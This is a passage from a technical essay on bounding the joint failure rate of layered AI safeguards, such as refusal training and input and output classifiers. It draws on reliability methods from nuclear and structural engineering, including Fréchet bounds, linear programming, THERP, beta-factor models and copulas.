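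If *p*₁ is the smaller of two known failure rates, the assessor's expected joint failure rate is at most

$$(1-d)\,p_1p_2 + d\,p_1$$

The first term uses the highest joint rate allowed if the assessor's belief is right, and the second uses the Fréchet limit if it is wrong. For the two classifiers in the example stack, with rates of 0.05 and 0.02 and 10% doubt, the bound is 0.0009 + 0.002 = 0.0029. More than two-thirds of this comes from the doubt. The result averages over the assessor's uncertainty and does not limit the true rate, which could still be 0.02.

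By this formula, a doubt of just 1% about the engineers' argument doubles the expected failure rate to about two in a million, and a doubt of 10% raises it to eleven in a million.

#### What failure-free tests add

Littlewood and Povyakalo's main theorem covers what happens after the whole system passes *N* tests without failing. Many complete sets of beliefs are consistent with the assessor's single number, and the theorem finds one that gives the highest expected failure rate after the tests. It puts probability 1 − *d* on the product, π = *p*₁*p*₂, and probability *d* on one higher rate, *z*. The bound is

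$$\max_{\pi\le z\le p_1}\frac{(1-d)(1-\pi)^N\pi+d(1-z)^Nz}{(1-d)(1-\pi)^N+d(1-z)^N}$$

The worst value of *z* is often below *p*₁. A system with a very high failure rate would probably have failed during the tests, so the greatest remaining concern is a rate high enough to cause harm but low enough to have produced no failures in the tests.

In their example, each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the doubt is 10%. Before any tests, the bound is about 1 in 10,000. After 2,000 tests without a system failure, the bound falls to about 2 in 100,000 and the doubt to 3.65%. For the two classifiers, a test of 500 representative harmful requests in which none got past both would lower the bound from 0.0029 to about 0.0011, almost as low as the product.

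More demanding targets can require far more testing. Littlewood and Povyakalo consider two channels with failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, whose product is a tenth of the one-in-a-million target. The system needs 43,667 failure-free tests with 10% doubt and 1,055 with 1% doubt. If the rates are instead 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the product is the same, but the system needs only 10,642 tests with 10% doubt and none with 5%. The better channel alone is close to the target, so the assessor relies less on the other.

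#### Where the doubt comes from

The hard part is justifying the size of the doubt. Littlewood and Povyakalo think the method may be most useful to a regulator, who can calculate how small the doubt would have to be to support a developer's claim and then judge whether so small a doubt is believable. They also suggest calculating the largest acceptable doubt for each of several similar systems that have already proved safe, and using the smallest of those figures for a new system.

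They estimate the doubt empirically, using the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment. A statistical test failed to reject the claim "not worse than independent" for 139 of 162 pairs, so they put the doubt in that claim at 14.2%. This is probably too low, because failing to reject the claim doesn't establish that it is true, particularly when joint failures are too rare for the test to detect modest dependence.

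A doubt of 10% would be hard to defend for many AI safeguards. If the same requests are difficult for the different layers, the doubt should be close to 100%, because even slight positive dependence makes the layers worse than independent. At 90% doubt, the bound for the two classifiers is 0.0181, barely below the bound of 0.02 that holds under any dependence.

An assessor can choose a more believable threshold, because the proof doesn't require the threshold to be the product. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that phi for the two classifiers is at most 0.2. By the identity, a phi of at most 0.2 means a joint failure rate of at most 0.0071, and accounting for the remaining 10% doubt gives an expected rate of at most 0.0084. This is nearly three times the bound based on "not worse than independent", but it allows for the positive dependence that shared difficulty would produce.

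## Narrowing the bounds with data on pairs of safeguards

A developer can run the same harmful requests past two safeguards and count how many both miss, instead of guessing how strongly their failures depend on each other. With three safeguards, measuring each one's miss rate and the joint miss rate for each pair leaves only the rate at which all three miss unknown. With more safeguards, many joint miss rates remain unknown, so the developer needs a way to find the highest and lowest risk consistent with the measurements.

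### Hailperin's linear programme

Hailperin's 1965 method uses linear programming to find these limits. On any request, each of *n* layers either misses or catches, which makes 2ⁿ possible patterns of failure. Hailperin treated the probability of each pattern as an unknown. Boros and Lee (2021), in *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions*, state his problem for the case where any one failure is enough. A more general version is

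$$\text{maximise or minimise}\;\sum_{S\ \text{harmful}} x_S \quad\text{subject to}$$

$$\sum_{S\ni i}x_S=p_i,\qquad \sum_{S\ni i,j}x_S=p_{ij},\qquad \sum_S x_S=1,\qquad x_S\ge 0$$

Here *S* is a set of layers, and *x*_S is the probability that exactly those layers miss. Each measured single rate *p*ᵢ and each measured pair rate *p*ᵢⱼ gives one equation. A pattern of misses is harmful in a redundant arrangement if every layer misses, and in a series arrangement if at least one does.

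This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve, because each line adds up unknowns without multiplying them together. If the analyst leaves out the pair equations, the answers are the Fréchet bounds. Each added equation narrows the bounds or leaves them unchanged. Each value between the two answers is consistent with some possible pattern of failures, so narrowing the bounds further requires more information.

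### The example stack with three measured pairs

Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful requests, 15 get past both refusal training and the input classifier, 14 get past refusal training and the output classifier, and 12 get past the two classifiers. Independence would give 5, 2 and 1. If *y* is the number that get past all three layers, the eight patterns are:

| Layers that miss | Requests per 1,000 |
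|---|---|
| All three | *y* |
| Refusal training and input classifier only | 15 − *y* |
| Refusal training and output classifier only | 14 − *y* |
| Input and output classifiers only | 12 − *y* |
| Refusal training only | 71 + *y* |
| Input classifier only | 23 + *y* |
| Output classifier only | *y* − 6 |
| None | 871 − *y* |

No row can be negative, so *y* must be at least 6 (from the row for the output classifier alone) and at most 12 (from the row for the two classifiers). All three layers miss between 0.6% and 1.2% of requests, which is 60 to 120 times the product of the single rates.

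The lower limit comes from the 20 requests that the output classifier misses. Refusal training also misses 14 of these, and the input classifier misses 12. Since 14 and 12 add up to 26, which is 6 more than 20, at least 6 of the requests must get past all three layers. This is the Fréchet bound applied to the output classifier's misses alone. The upper limit is the smallest pair count, because a request that gets past all three layers gets past every pair.

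For the series arrangement, the table gives 129 + *y* requests that at least one layer misses. The risk is therefore between 0.135 and 0.141, a narrower range than the 0.10 to 0.17 obtained from the single rates alone.

The pair data lower the redundant stack's worst case only from 2% to 1.2%, but they raise its best case from zero to 0.6%. This settles the earlier question of whether the stack meets a limit of 0.1%, because it exceeds that limit under every pattern of failures that fits the data. It would meet a limit of 1.5%, but determining whether it meets a limit of 1% would require counting *y*.

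In the earlier wiring where a block requires two flags, 41 − 2*y* requests per thousand get through. The pair data cut the worst case for this wiring from 70 per thousand to 29. The new worst case occurs when *y* is 6, which is the best case for the redundant arrangement.

### Formulas that give the same bounds or looser ones

Mathematicians have also found formulas that bound the chance of at least one failure without solving a linear programme. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2022), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, explain how the two approaches are related. Each single rate and each pair rate has a weight, and the total for a pattern of failure is the sum of the weights of the layers and pairs that miss. If the total is at least 1 for every harmful pattern and never negative for any pattern, the sum of the measured rates, multiplied by the same weights, is an upper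 bound on risk. Finding the weights that give the lowest upper bound is a linear programme called the dual, and its answer equals that of the original. Many published formulas use weights that satisfy these conditions but may not give the lowest bound.

Hunter's 1976 formula gives every layer a weight of 1 and subtracts some of the pairs. The chosen pairs must link all the layers without forming a loop, a structure that mathematicians call a spanning tree. For the example stack, the best choice is to subtract the two pairs that include refusal training:

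$$0.10+0.05+0.02-0.015-0.014=0.141$$

A request that only the two classifiers miss scores 2, and every other missed request scores 1. The formula is therefore exact if there are no requests that only the two classifiers miss, which is true when *y* is 12.

Kounias had published a more restrictive version in 1968, in which all the subtracted pairs must share one layer. With three layers, every spanning tree has that form, so Kounias's and Hunter's formulas agree. With four layers they can differ, and neither always gives the tightest possible bound. In a four-event example from Ramachandra and Natarajan, Kounias's formula gives 0.803, Hunter's gives 0.800, and Hailperin's programme gives 0.784.

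Hunter's formula is the best possible if the developer knows only a minimum for each pair rate. This could happen if the developer has found some requests that defeat both layers but suspects there are more.

The simplest lower bound is Bonferroni's, which subtracts the sum of the pair rates from the sum of the single rates: 0.17 − 0.041 = 0.129. This correctly counts a request once if one or two layers miss it, but counts it 3 − 3 = 0 times if all three do. The bound would therefore be exact only if *y* were zero, which the pair data rule out.

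Dawson and Sankoff improved on this bound for cases where failures overlap heavily. If *S*₁ is the sum of the single rates and *S*₂ the sum of the pair rates, their bound is

$$P(\text{at least one fails})\ge\frac{2}{k+1}S_1-\frac{2}{k(k+1)}S_2,\qquad k=1+\left\lfloor\frac{2S_2}{S_1}\right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. For the example stack, *k* is 1 and the bound is again Bonferroni's 0.129. If three layers each missed 5% of requests and each pair jointly missed 4%, Bonferroni's bound would be 0.03, which is worse than the 0.05 that any single layer guarantees. Dawson and Sankoff's bound would be 0.06, the same as the programme's.

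*Lower Bounds on the Probability of a Finite Union of Events* (2014) studies bounds that use slightly more detail: each event's own rate and the sum of its overlaps with the others. One of these, the KAT bound, gives 0.131 for the example stack. The table compares the results for the chance that at least one layer misses:

| Information used | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Single rates | 0.10 | 0.17 |
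| Sum of the single rates and sum of the pair rates | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| Each layer's rate and its total overlap (KAT) | 0.131 | |
| Single rates and two of the pairs (Hunter) | | 0.141 |
| All single and pair rates (Hailperin's programme) | 0.135 | 0.141 |

The programme's lower bound is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.015 = 0.135, the chance that refusal training or the input classifier misses. This bound is reached when the output classifier never misses a request that both of the others catch.

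### Independent pairs can still fail together as a group

Suppose the developer had instead found that every pair was exactly independent, with joint rates of 0.005, 0.002 and 0.001. The same calculation then puts the triple failure rate between 0 and 0.001, and the upper bound is ten times the product of the three single rates. In the worst case, refusal training misses every request that gets past both classifiers. Phi is zero for all three pairs, so testing the layers in pairs could not reveal this dependence.

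Adding layers makes the gap larger. Suppose each layer misses 5% of requests and every pair is independent. All the layers could still miss the same 0.25% of requests, while each remaining miss is caught by all the other layers. This is possible with up to 21 layers. Evidence that the pairs are independent therefore justifies multiplying the miss rates of two layers, but it doesn't guarantee that adding a third layer, or any more up to the 21st, lowers the share of requests that all layers miss.

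Ramachandra and Natarajan give an example with twelve events whose probabilities range from 6.5% to 97%. If the events were fully independent, all twelve would happen together about 2.7 times in a million. If independence holds only within each pair, they could all happen together 0.64% of the time, more than 2,300 times as often. That figure is the product of the two smallest probabilities.

Their main theorem covers the series arrangement. With the failure rates in increasing order, so that *p*ₙ is the largest, the tightest upper bound for events that are independent in pairs is

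$$P(\text{at least one fails})\le\min\Bigl\{\,p_1+\cdots+p_n-p_n(p_1+\cdots+p_{n-1}),\;1\Bigr\}$$

Kounias's formula already gave this as a valid bound. Ramachandra and Natarajan proved that, for any individual failure rates, some pattern of failures reaches it. For the example stack, the bound is 0.163, compared with 0.17 if any dependence is allowed and 0.162 under full independence.

They also proved that the bound for arbitrary dependence is never more than 4/3 of this one, so knowing that every pair is independent can lower the worst case for a series arrangement by at most a quarter. The full reduction occurs when the largest rate is one half and the others add up to one half. When many components have small, equal rates that add up to 1, there is almost no reduction, and the worst case remains about 1.58 times the risk under full independence.

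### Buildings, bridges and larger stacks

Structural engineers used pairwise bounds long before AI developers needed them. A frame can collapse in several ways, which are dependent because the same loads contribute to each. *Bounds on the Reliability of Structural Systems* argued that engineers could bound the reliability of such a structure fairly easily, but that calculating it exactly would be extremely difficult even if they knew the full joint distribution.

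The standard pairwise bounds in this field add the failure modes one at a time. For the lower bound, the engineer adds each new mode's probability minus its overlaps with all earlier modes, or zero if that is negative. For the upper bound, the engineer subtracts only the largest of those overlaps. In the example stack, taking refusal training, the input classifier and the output classifier in that order gives bounds of 0.135 and 0.141, the same as Hailperin's programme.

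Ditlevsen (1982) reported in *System Reliability Bounding by Conditioning* that such bounds are very narrow when the structure is highly reliable and most correlations between its safety margins are below about 0.5. For stronger correlations, he applied the bounds conditionally. A safety margin is the amount by which strength exceeds load, so these correlations differ from phi coefficients, which measure correlation between the failures themselves. If two normally distributed margins have a correlation of 0.5 and each failure has a probability of 1%, phi is only about 0.12. Ditlevsen's result also concerns series systems, so it gives no reason to expect narrow bounds for redundant safeguards.

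The formulas also don't cover systems that mix AND and OR gates. *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming* (Song and Der Kiureghian, 2003) used Hailperin's approach to bound those too. The analyst only has to list the patterns of component failure that cause the system to fail. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) notes that engineers often use bounds of this general kind when a system has too many components for the usual integral.

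#### The cost of adding layers

The programme doubles in size with each added layer. Eight layers have 256 patterns, which a computer can handle easily, but twenty have more than a million and thirty have more than a billion. Padmanabhan and Natarajan (2019), in *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables*, note that finding the tightest bounds from all the pair rates is NP-hard. They show that the problem becomes manageable when the measured pairs form a tree, as they do if a developer compares each layer only with the next one in the pipeline.

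For large systems, it can be hard even to check whether a set of pair rates is possible. Suppose the output classifier misses 20 requests per thousand, of which 19 also get past refusal training and 18 also get past the input classifier. At least 17 requests must then get past all three layers. If a separate test finds that only 15 get past both refusal training and the input classifier, no pattern of failures fits the data, although each pair rate looks plausible by itself. For a small stack, the software would report that the programme has no solution. The likely cause is that the pairs were tested on different kinds of request.

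Engineers have found ways to make large problems smaller. *Multi-scale reliability analysis and updating of complex systems* (2008) splits a system into subsystems and bounds each one. In *A Study of System Reliability Analysis Using Linear Programming*, Chang and Mori (2014) argue that suitable subsystems can be difficult or impossible to choose, and propose a relaxed linear programme instead.

Boros and Lee studied a reduced programme that groups failure patterns by how many components fail and whether a given component is among them. For 18 components, this replaces about 262,000 unknowns with 324. In random examples of that size, the upper bound on the chance of at least one failure was on average 16.6% above the tightest possible value. Boros and Lee cut this error to 13.7% by adding constraints that earlier versions had left out. The lower bounds were on average within about 2% of the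 tightest possible values. Most AI stacks have few enough layers that a developer can solve the full programme and avoid these errors.

### Allowing for sampling error

The example has so far treated the pair rates as exact, but a developer only has counts from a limited test. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a certificate that allows for this without assuming anything about dependence between components. They designed it for the agent chains described earlier, so it gives a lower limit on reliability. The calculation has three steps:

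1. Count how often each agent succeeds, how often each pair succeeds on the same task, and, if the data allow, how often each group of three does.
2. Put an exact confidence interval, known as a Clopper–Pearson interval, around each measured rate. To be 95% confident in *J* intervals at once, allow each a 5%/*J* chance of being wrong.
3. Run Hailperin's programme with these intervals in place of the exact rates. The lowest chance of complete success is the certified reliability.

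If every interval contains its true rate, the true pattern of failures is among those the programme allows, so the certified figure can't be too high. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is 5%. This is the Fréchet bound for an OR gate, so it holds even though the counts come from the same tasks and their errors are related.

By contrast, the method in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) handles sampling error for systems whose components are independent, so its confidence limits would not account for shared failures.

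#### What extra measurements gained

In the earlier example of four agents, the individual success rates alone did not guarantee any reliability. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the same is true of any chain of *m* agents whose average success rate is at most 1 − 1/*m*, so a chain of ten needs an average above 90%. In a three-agent version of their experiment, agents running the same model succeeded on about 61% of tasks. A chain of three needs an average above about 67%, so even a chain that short would have no guaranteed reliability at that rate.

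They tested the certificate on four agents that ran the same model on 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.28% of the tasks. The first calculation used 10 measured quantities, the four single rates and six pair rates. The second added the four rates at which groups of three succeeded:

| | 10 quantities | 14 quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds if the measured rates were exact | 0.5077 to 0.5565 | 0.5272 to 0.5342 |
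| Width of those bounds | 0.0488 | 0.0070 |
| Certified reliability | 0.2455 | 0.4116 |

The extra measurements cut the width of the bounds by 85.7% and raised the certified reliability by 16.6 percentage points. With 14 quantities, not knowing the dependence hardly matters, and nearly all of the gap between 0.4116 and the observed 0.5328 comes from sampling error. Each interval extends roughly five percentage points on either side of its measured rate, and the programme combines the least favourable values.

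Adding measurements could lower the certified reliability, because each new quantity takes a share of the 5% allowance for error, which widens all the other intervals. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by dividing the allowance among all 14 quantities from the start, even if they use only 10. This lowers the first certified reliability from 0.2455 to 0.2357, but guarantees that adding the remaining measurements can't lower it further.

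#### How many requests the example stack would need

Sampling error is a greater problem for rare joint failures. Suppose the developer of the example stack observes exactly the single and pair rates given earlier, and applies the same method with 95% confidence to the chance that all three layers miss:

| Harmful requests tested | Bounds on triple failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 to 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0 to 1.5% |
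| 100,000 | 0.3% to 1.3% |
| Unlimited | 0.6% to 1.2% |

With 1,000 requests, the data can't even rule out the product of the single rates. The lower bound depends on a small difference, 14 + 12 − 20, which errors in the three counts can easily hide.

If the developer ran all three layers on the same requests, it would be better to count directly how often all three failed. Nine such failures in a sample of 1,000 would give a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.7% without a programme. Bhardwaj and colleagues also use the direct count when someone has run the whole system, and otherwise calculate from pairs and larger groups. With the direct count, they would certify a reliability of about 0.50 for their four agents instead of 0.4116. Pair data are most useful when different teams have tested different combinations of layers on comparable requests.

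The certificate still assumes independence between tasks, though not between agents. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked for dependence between successive tasks and found that it inflated the variance of the estimates by at most 15%. Assuming 50% inflation lowered the certified reliability of the four agents from 0.4116 to 0.3847. Each certificate applies only to the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents that produced the data, so a developer who upgrades one model has to measure the joint rates again.

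## The case for assigning a level of dependence by judgement or model

A developer who has to remeasure joint failure rates after every upgrade will often have to make a decision before the new measurements exist. Until then, the risk of the example stack could be anywhere from 0 to 2%, and multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives 0.01%. Choosing either 0.01% or 2% as the estimate is already a judgement about dependence. Analysts who assign a level of dependence argue that the true risk probably lies between these two figures, and that an informed guess about where is more useful than either.

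Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want AI developers to estimate the dependence between safeguards. They argue that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs, and that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence. In one framework they suggest, regulators would require developers to model dependence, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

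Nuclear risk analysts have faced this problem for decades. One of their compromises is to take the geometric mean of the two extremes, which is about 0.14% for the example stack. They also have methods that start from reasons why two failures might be linked.

### Five levels for successive human actions

The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, described it in a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final edition followed in 1983. THERP deals with sequences of human actions, such as an operator who fails to open one valve and must then open another. The analyst starts with a basic probability *p* that the operator gets the second action wrong, leaving aside any effect of the first. If the first action failed,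 the analyst raises *p* according to one of five levels:

| Level of dependence | Probability that the next action fails | Result if *p* is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as a single formula:

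$$P(\text{next fails}\mid\text{previous failed}) = w+(1-w)\,p$$

The weight *w*, called the degree of dependence, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When errors are rare, the weight matters far more than *p*. At low dependence (*w* = 1/20), for example, the next action fails at least 5% of the time after an earlier failure, however reliable the operator normally is.

For two layers with the same failure rate, *w* is the phi coefficient, so low, moderate and high dependence correspond to phi values of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5. The two AI judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions and both missed the same 5.2%, so their phi was about 0.43, close to "high".

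Yang and Park write that Swain and Guttmann gave no documented technical basis for the weights and recommended that others revise them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Swain and Guttmann made modest claims for their numbers, which they thought adequate for comparing arrangements within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants".

Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from experiments. They used records of students raising the power of a simulated nuclear plant from 2% to 50%. For each pair of actions, they took the trials in which the first action failed, calculated how often the second failed too, and solved the formula for *w*. The eight pairs they list gave weights from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's 14% for moderate dependence.

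These estimates are probably too high. Each is based on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the list includes only pairs that had a joint failure. Yang and Park also set *p* at 0.001, a standard value for trained operators, although the first actions in these pairs failed in 6% to 33% of trials. In one pair, the second action failed in about 20% of the trials where the first had failed, which gave a weight of 20%. If students would have got the second action wrong 20% of the time anyway, the weight would be zero.

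### How analysts choose a level

In THERP, the analyst picks a level of dependence by judging how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. SPAR-H, a simpler method from 2005, replaces much of this judgement with a table. The analyst records whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time and in the same place, and whether the crew gets new cues between them. The answers determine the level, and the analyst then applies the THERP formula. In the NRC's guidance for SPAR-H, this adjustment is the fourth of five steps and comes after the analyst has adjusted the error rate for working conditions.

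NRC staff later developed a method that requires the analyst to explain *how* the first failure would make the second more likely. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, describe a quick version that works as follows:

1. Check whether the two actions share a function or system, a time period, personnel, a location or a procedure. If they share none of these, treat them as independent. If both rely on the same faulty procedure and nobody would have a chance to recover from the problem, treat them as completely dependent.
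2. For each thing they share, go through a list of ways in which the first failure could affect the second, and discard those that don't apply. For example, a crew might misread the situation during the first action and carry the mistake into the second.
3. Rate each remaining effect as low, medium or high, and look up its value. A crew's mistaken picture of the situation has a value of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3. Distraction from working in the same place at the same time has a value of only 0.002, 0.005 or 0.007.
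4. Combine these values, *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, with the basic probability *p*:

$$P(\text{second fails}\mid\text{first failed}) = 1-(1-p)(1-d_1)\cdots(1-d_m)$$

Suppose an action has a basic failure probability of 1%. The first failure gives the crew a slightly biased view of the situation (0.05) and makes colleagues' checks ineffective (0.01). The probability of a second failure is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 6.9%. This is THERP's formula with a weight of about 6%, but another analyst can see where the 6% comes from and challenge each part.

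Kichline and colleagues also require analysts who lack information to keep any effect they can't rule out and to choose "high" for any effect they can't rate. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a lower estimate. The rule resembles the argument for bounds that hold under any dependence, but produces a less extreme number.

The guidance is a research document and is not binding. The NRC invited the public to comment on it by 26 January 2026 in a Federal Register notice, *Research Information Letter Report* (2025).

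### Floors on joint human error

Some analysts also set a minimum for the probability that all the human actions in a series fail. Three actions that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would all fail together once in a billion attempts if they were independent. Sceptics doubt that any crew is so reliable, or that analysts have found every important cause of dependence. An analyst might therefore use a minimum of, say, 1 in 100,000 whenever the calculated figure is lower.

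Kichline and colleagues allow such a floor even when the analyst has discarded every effect on the list, because finding no reason for dependence doesn't mean that the actions are independent.

A developer could similarly decide never to claim a risk below 0.1% for a safeguard stack, however many layers it has. The estimate for the example stack under independence would then rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. This floor would stop the developer from making very low claims just by adding layers, but it would not limit the true risk, which could still be 2%. It would also hide real improvements once the calculated risk was below 0.1%, because the reported risk would stay at 0.1%.

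### Why the order of the layers changes the answer

Suppose an analyst judges that dependence between the layers of the example stack is high. Starting with refusal training, the weakest layer, and continuing with the input and output classifiers, the analyst gets 0.10 × 0.525 × 0.51 = 0.0268. Starting with the output classifier, the strongest, and working back gives 0.02 × 0.525 × 0.55 = 0.0058. The order matters at every level except zero:

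| Level of dependence | Weakest layer first | Strongest layer first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Low | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| Moderate | 0.0030 | 0.0008 |
| High | 0.0268 | 0.0058 |
| Complete | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The figure of 0.0268 is impossible because the Fréchet maximum is 0.02. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 get past refusal training. Under the formula, 52.5 of those also get past the input classifier, and the output classifier misses 51% of the 52.5, or about 27 requests. But the output classifier misses only 20 of the 1,000 requests in total.

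The contradiction comes from using *p* in a way THERP did not intend. In THERP, *p* is an operator's error rate before any effect of earlier failures, so the operator's overall error rate can be higher than *p*. The rates in the example stack are overall rates, because they come from tests on all harmful requests, including the ones that other layers miss. They therefore already include any extra failures that the shared difficulty causes. Similarly, Yang and Park assumed that earlier actions had already affected every error rate in their experiment, so they took the value of 0.001 from SPAR-H.

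*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) showed that the THERP formulas are inconsistent with the laws of probability when *p* is an overall rate. For two events with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the joint probability is *wp*₁ + (1 − *w*)*p*₁*p*₂ in one order and *wp*₂ + (1 − *w*)*p*₁*p*₂ in the other. These are equal only if *w* is zero or the rates are equal.

In Herberger and Boring's example, the first event has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.04. The second can occur in at most 0.04/0.7, or 5.7%, of the cases where the first does. Even THERP's low level of dependence gives 8.8%, which exceeds this maximum. Herberger and Boring compare THERP's joint probabilities with a limit on conditional probabilities, so their figures differ from these, but their conclusion holds.

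They propose replacing the 1 in the formula with the highest conditional probability that the two rates allow. High dependence is then halfway from independence to that maximum, intermediate dependence a quarter of the way, and low dependence an eighth. They also define matching levels for negative dependence, which THERP doesn't cover. For refusal training and the input classifier, high dependence now gives a joint failure rate of 0.0275 in either order.

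With three layers, the result can still depend on the order in which they are added. Adding one layer at a time under the new rule gives 0.0103 from weakest to strongest and 0.0058 from strongest to weakest, though both are below the maximum of 0.02.

An analyst who keeps the original formulas can avoid impossible results by starting with the strongest layer. Each further step multiplies that layer's failure rate by a number no greater than 1, so the result can't exceed the Fréchet maximum. But "high" dependence then means that each extra layer still catches about half of what has got through. If the same hard requests defeat every layer, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, an extra layer may catch much less.

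### What carries over to human reviewers

THERP and its successors fit human review better than they fit classifiers. Swain and Guttmann cover "human redundancy", in which one person checks another's work, and estimate the probabilities that a checker will overlook an error. An AI developer uses a similar arrangement when two people review the same conversations. If each reviewer misses 10% of harmful conversations, both will miss 1% if their errors are independent, 1.45% at low dependence and 5.5% at high dependence. The order of the reviewers doesn't affect these results because their miss rates are equal.

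Kichline and colleagues list several effects that have close parallels in AI review. A reviewer who sees that a colleague has cleared a conversation may adopt the colleague's reading of it, much as a crew can fall into groupthink. A long queue puts both reviewers under time pressure. If their written guidelines wrongly permit some kind of harm, both will approve it, which is complete dependence for those conversations. A developer could weaken the first effect by hiding the earlier verdict from the second reviewer, but that wouldn't help with faulty guidelines.

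The numbers are harder to apply to content review than the questions are. Kichline and colleagues derived their values for trained nuclear crews who follow procedures and whom no attacker is trying to mislead. One content reviewer's mistake may affect the next reviewer more or less strongly than it would among those crews.

The methods also describe a different cause of joint failure from the one that matters most for classifiers. In THERP, the first failure changes the situation in which the second person acts. A classifier tends to miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse because they are hard for both layers, perhaps because both learned from similar data. The model's failure does not itself impair the classifier. An analyst judging two classifiers would need to consider their training data, base models and the features they rely on, and neither THERP nor IDHEAS-DEP supplies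 values for those.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers use a different method for machines, whose failures often come from common causes such as fire or a manufacturing defect. The beta-factor model divides each component's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every component at once, and the rest happen independently. For two layers with the same failure rate *p*, the joint failure rate is approximately

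$$P(\text{both fail})\approx\beta p+\bigl[(1-\beta)p\bigr]^2$$

If two layers each miss 5% of requests and β is 10%, the probability that both miss a request through a shared cause is 0.005. Their separate failures coincide with probability 0.045 × 0.045, or about 0.002. The total is 0.0070, almost three times the 0.0025 expected under independence.

A third layer of the same quality would lower the risk only to 0.0051, and no number of extra layers could bring it below 0.005. If the layers failed independently, the third would cut the risk from 0.0025 to 0.000125. In the model, shared causes of failure put a floor on the risk of a redundant system, and a developer can lower that floor by removing those causes.

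The model needs adjusting when layers have different failure rates. Ten per cent of the input classifier's miss rate is 0.005, and ten per cent of the output classifier's is 0.002, but a cause that disables both can have only one rate. The analyst has to choose which to use. Using 0.002 gives a joint failure rate of about 0.0029, and using 0.005 gives about 0.0057, roughly twice as high.

In nuclear power, analysts estimate β and similar parameters from historical records of multiple failures. If a record contained 200 pump failures and 20 of them came from causes that also disabled the neighbouring pump, β would be 10%. This works because many plants have used similar pumps, valves and generators for decades and because staff notice when a pump stops.

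AI developers have no comparable record. Touzet and colleagues list the lack of historical data and outside researchers' limited access to models among the main sources of uncertainty about AI risk. Developers also replace models and classifiers often, so older failures may be a poor guide to the current stack. A harmful request that gets past every layer may leave no sign that anything failed, so even careful logging would undercount shared failures.

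A developer could estimate β by running both layers on the same harmful requests, but that test would measure the joint failure rate directly. Borrowing a value such as 10% from nuclear plants is useful mainly for checking how much a decision depends on assuming independence. If a stack meets its target at β = 0 but not at β = 1%, the developer needs better evidence about shared failures.

### Copulas and models fitted to data

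A copula is a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. For two layers with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the joint failure rate is *C*(*p*₁, *p*₂), where *C* is the copula. The copula for independence is the product of the two rates. The upper and lower Fréchet bounds on joint failure are the copulas for what Ferson and colleagues call perfect and opposite dependence. Other copulas fall between those bounds, and many have a parameter that an analyst can set by judgement or fit to data.

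One standard choice is the Gaussian one-factor copula. It gives each layer a hidden score for each request, which is the sum of a component shared by all layers and one specific to that layer, both normally distributed. The layer misses the request if its score falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to match the layer's failure rate. The shared component represents the difficulty of the request. Giving it more weight makes the scores more strongly correlated, so the layers fail together more often.

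For the example stack, a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden scores gives a joint failure rate of about 0.0039. That is 39 times the product of the single rates and about a fifth of the Fréchet maximum. Unlike the THERP formulas, the copula always agrees with the stated rates and gives the same result whatever the order of the layers. It also extends to any number of layers without additional parameters.

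The weakness of a copula model is that the copula's shape may determine results that the data do not. Single and pair failure rates only partly determine how often all three layers fail together, and choosing a Gaussian copula settles the rest by assumption.

#### More data can make a wrong model's guarantee worse

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this assumption can destroy a statistical guarantee. Suppose an analyst fits a dependence model to data on a chain of agents and uses it to calculate a lower bound on the chance that every agent succeeds. The analyst wants 95% confidence that the true chance is at least as high as the bound. If the model has the wrong shape, it may settle on a figure that is too high by some amount Δ, however much data the analyst collects:

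$$\Delta=R_{\text{model}}-R_{\text{true}}>0$$

The analyst sets the bound somewhat below the model's estimate to allow for sampling error. This margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, but Δ stays the same. Once the margin is smaller than Δ, the bound usually lies above the true reliability. By the theorem, the probability that the bound is valid tends to zero as the data accumulate. The interval narrows around a value that is too high, and the analyst cannot detect the error from the interval.

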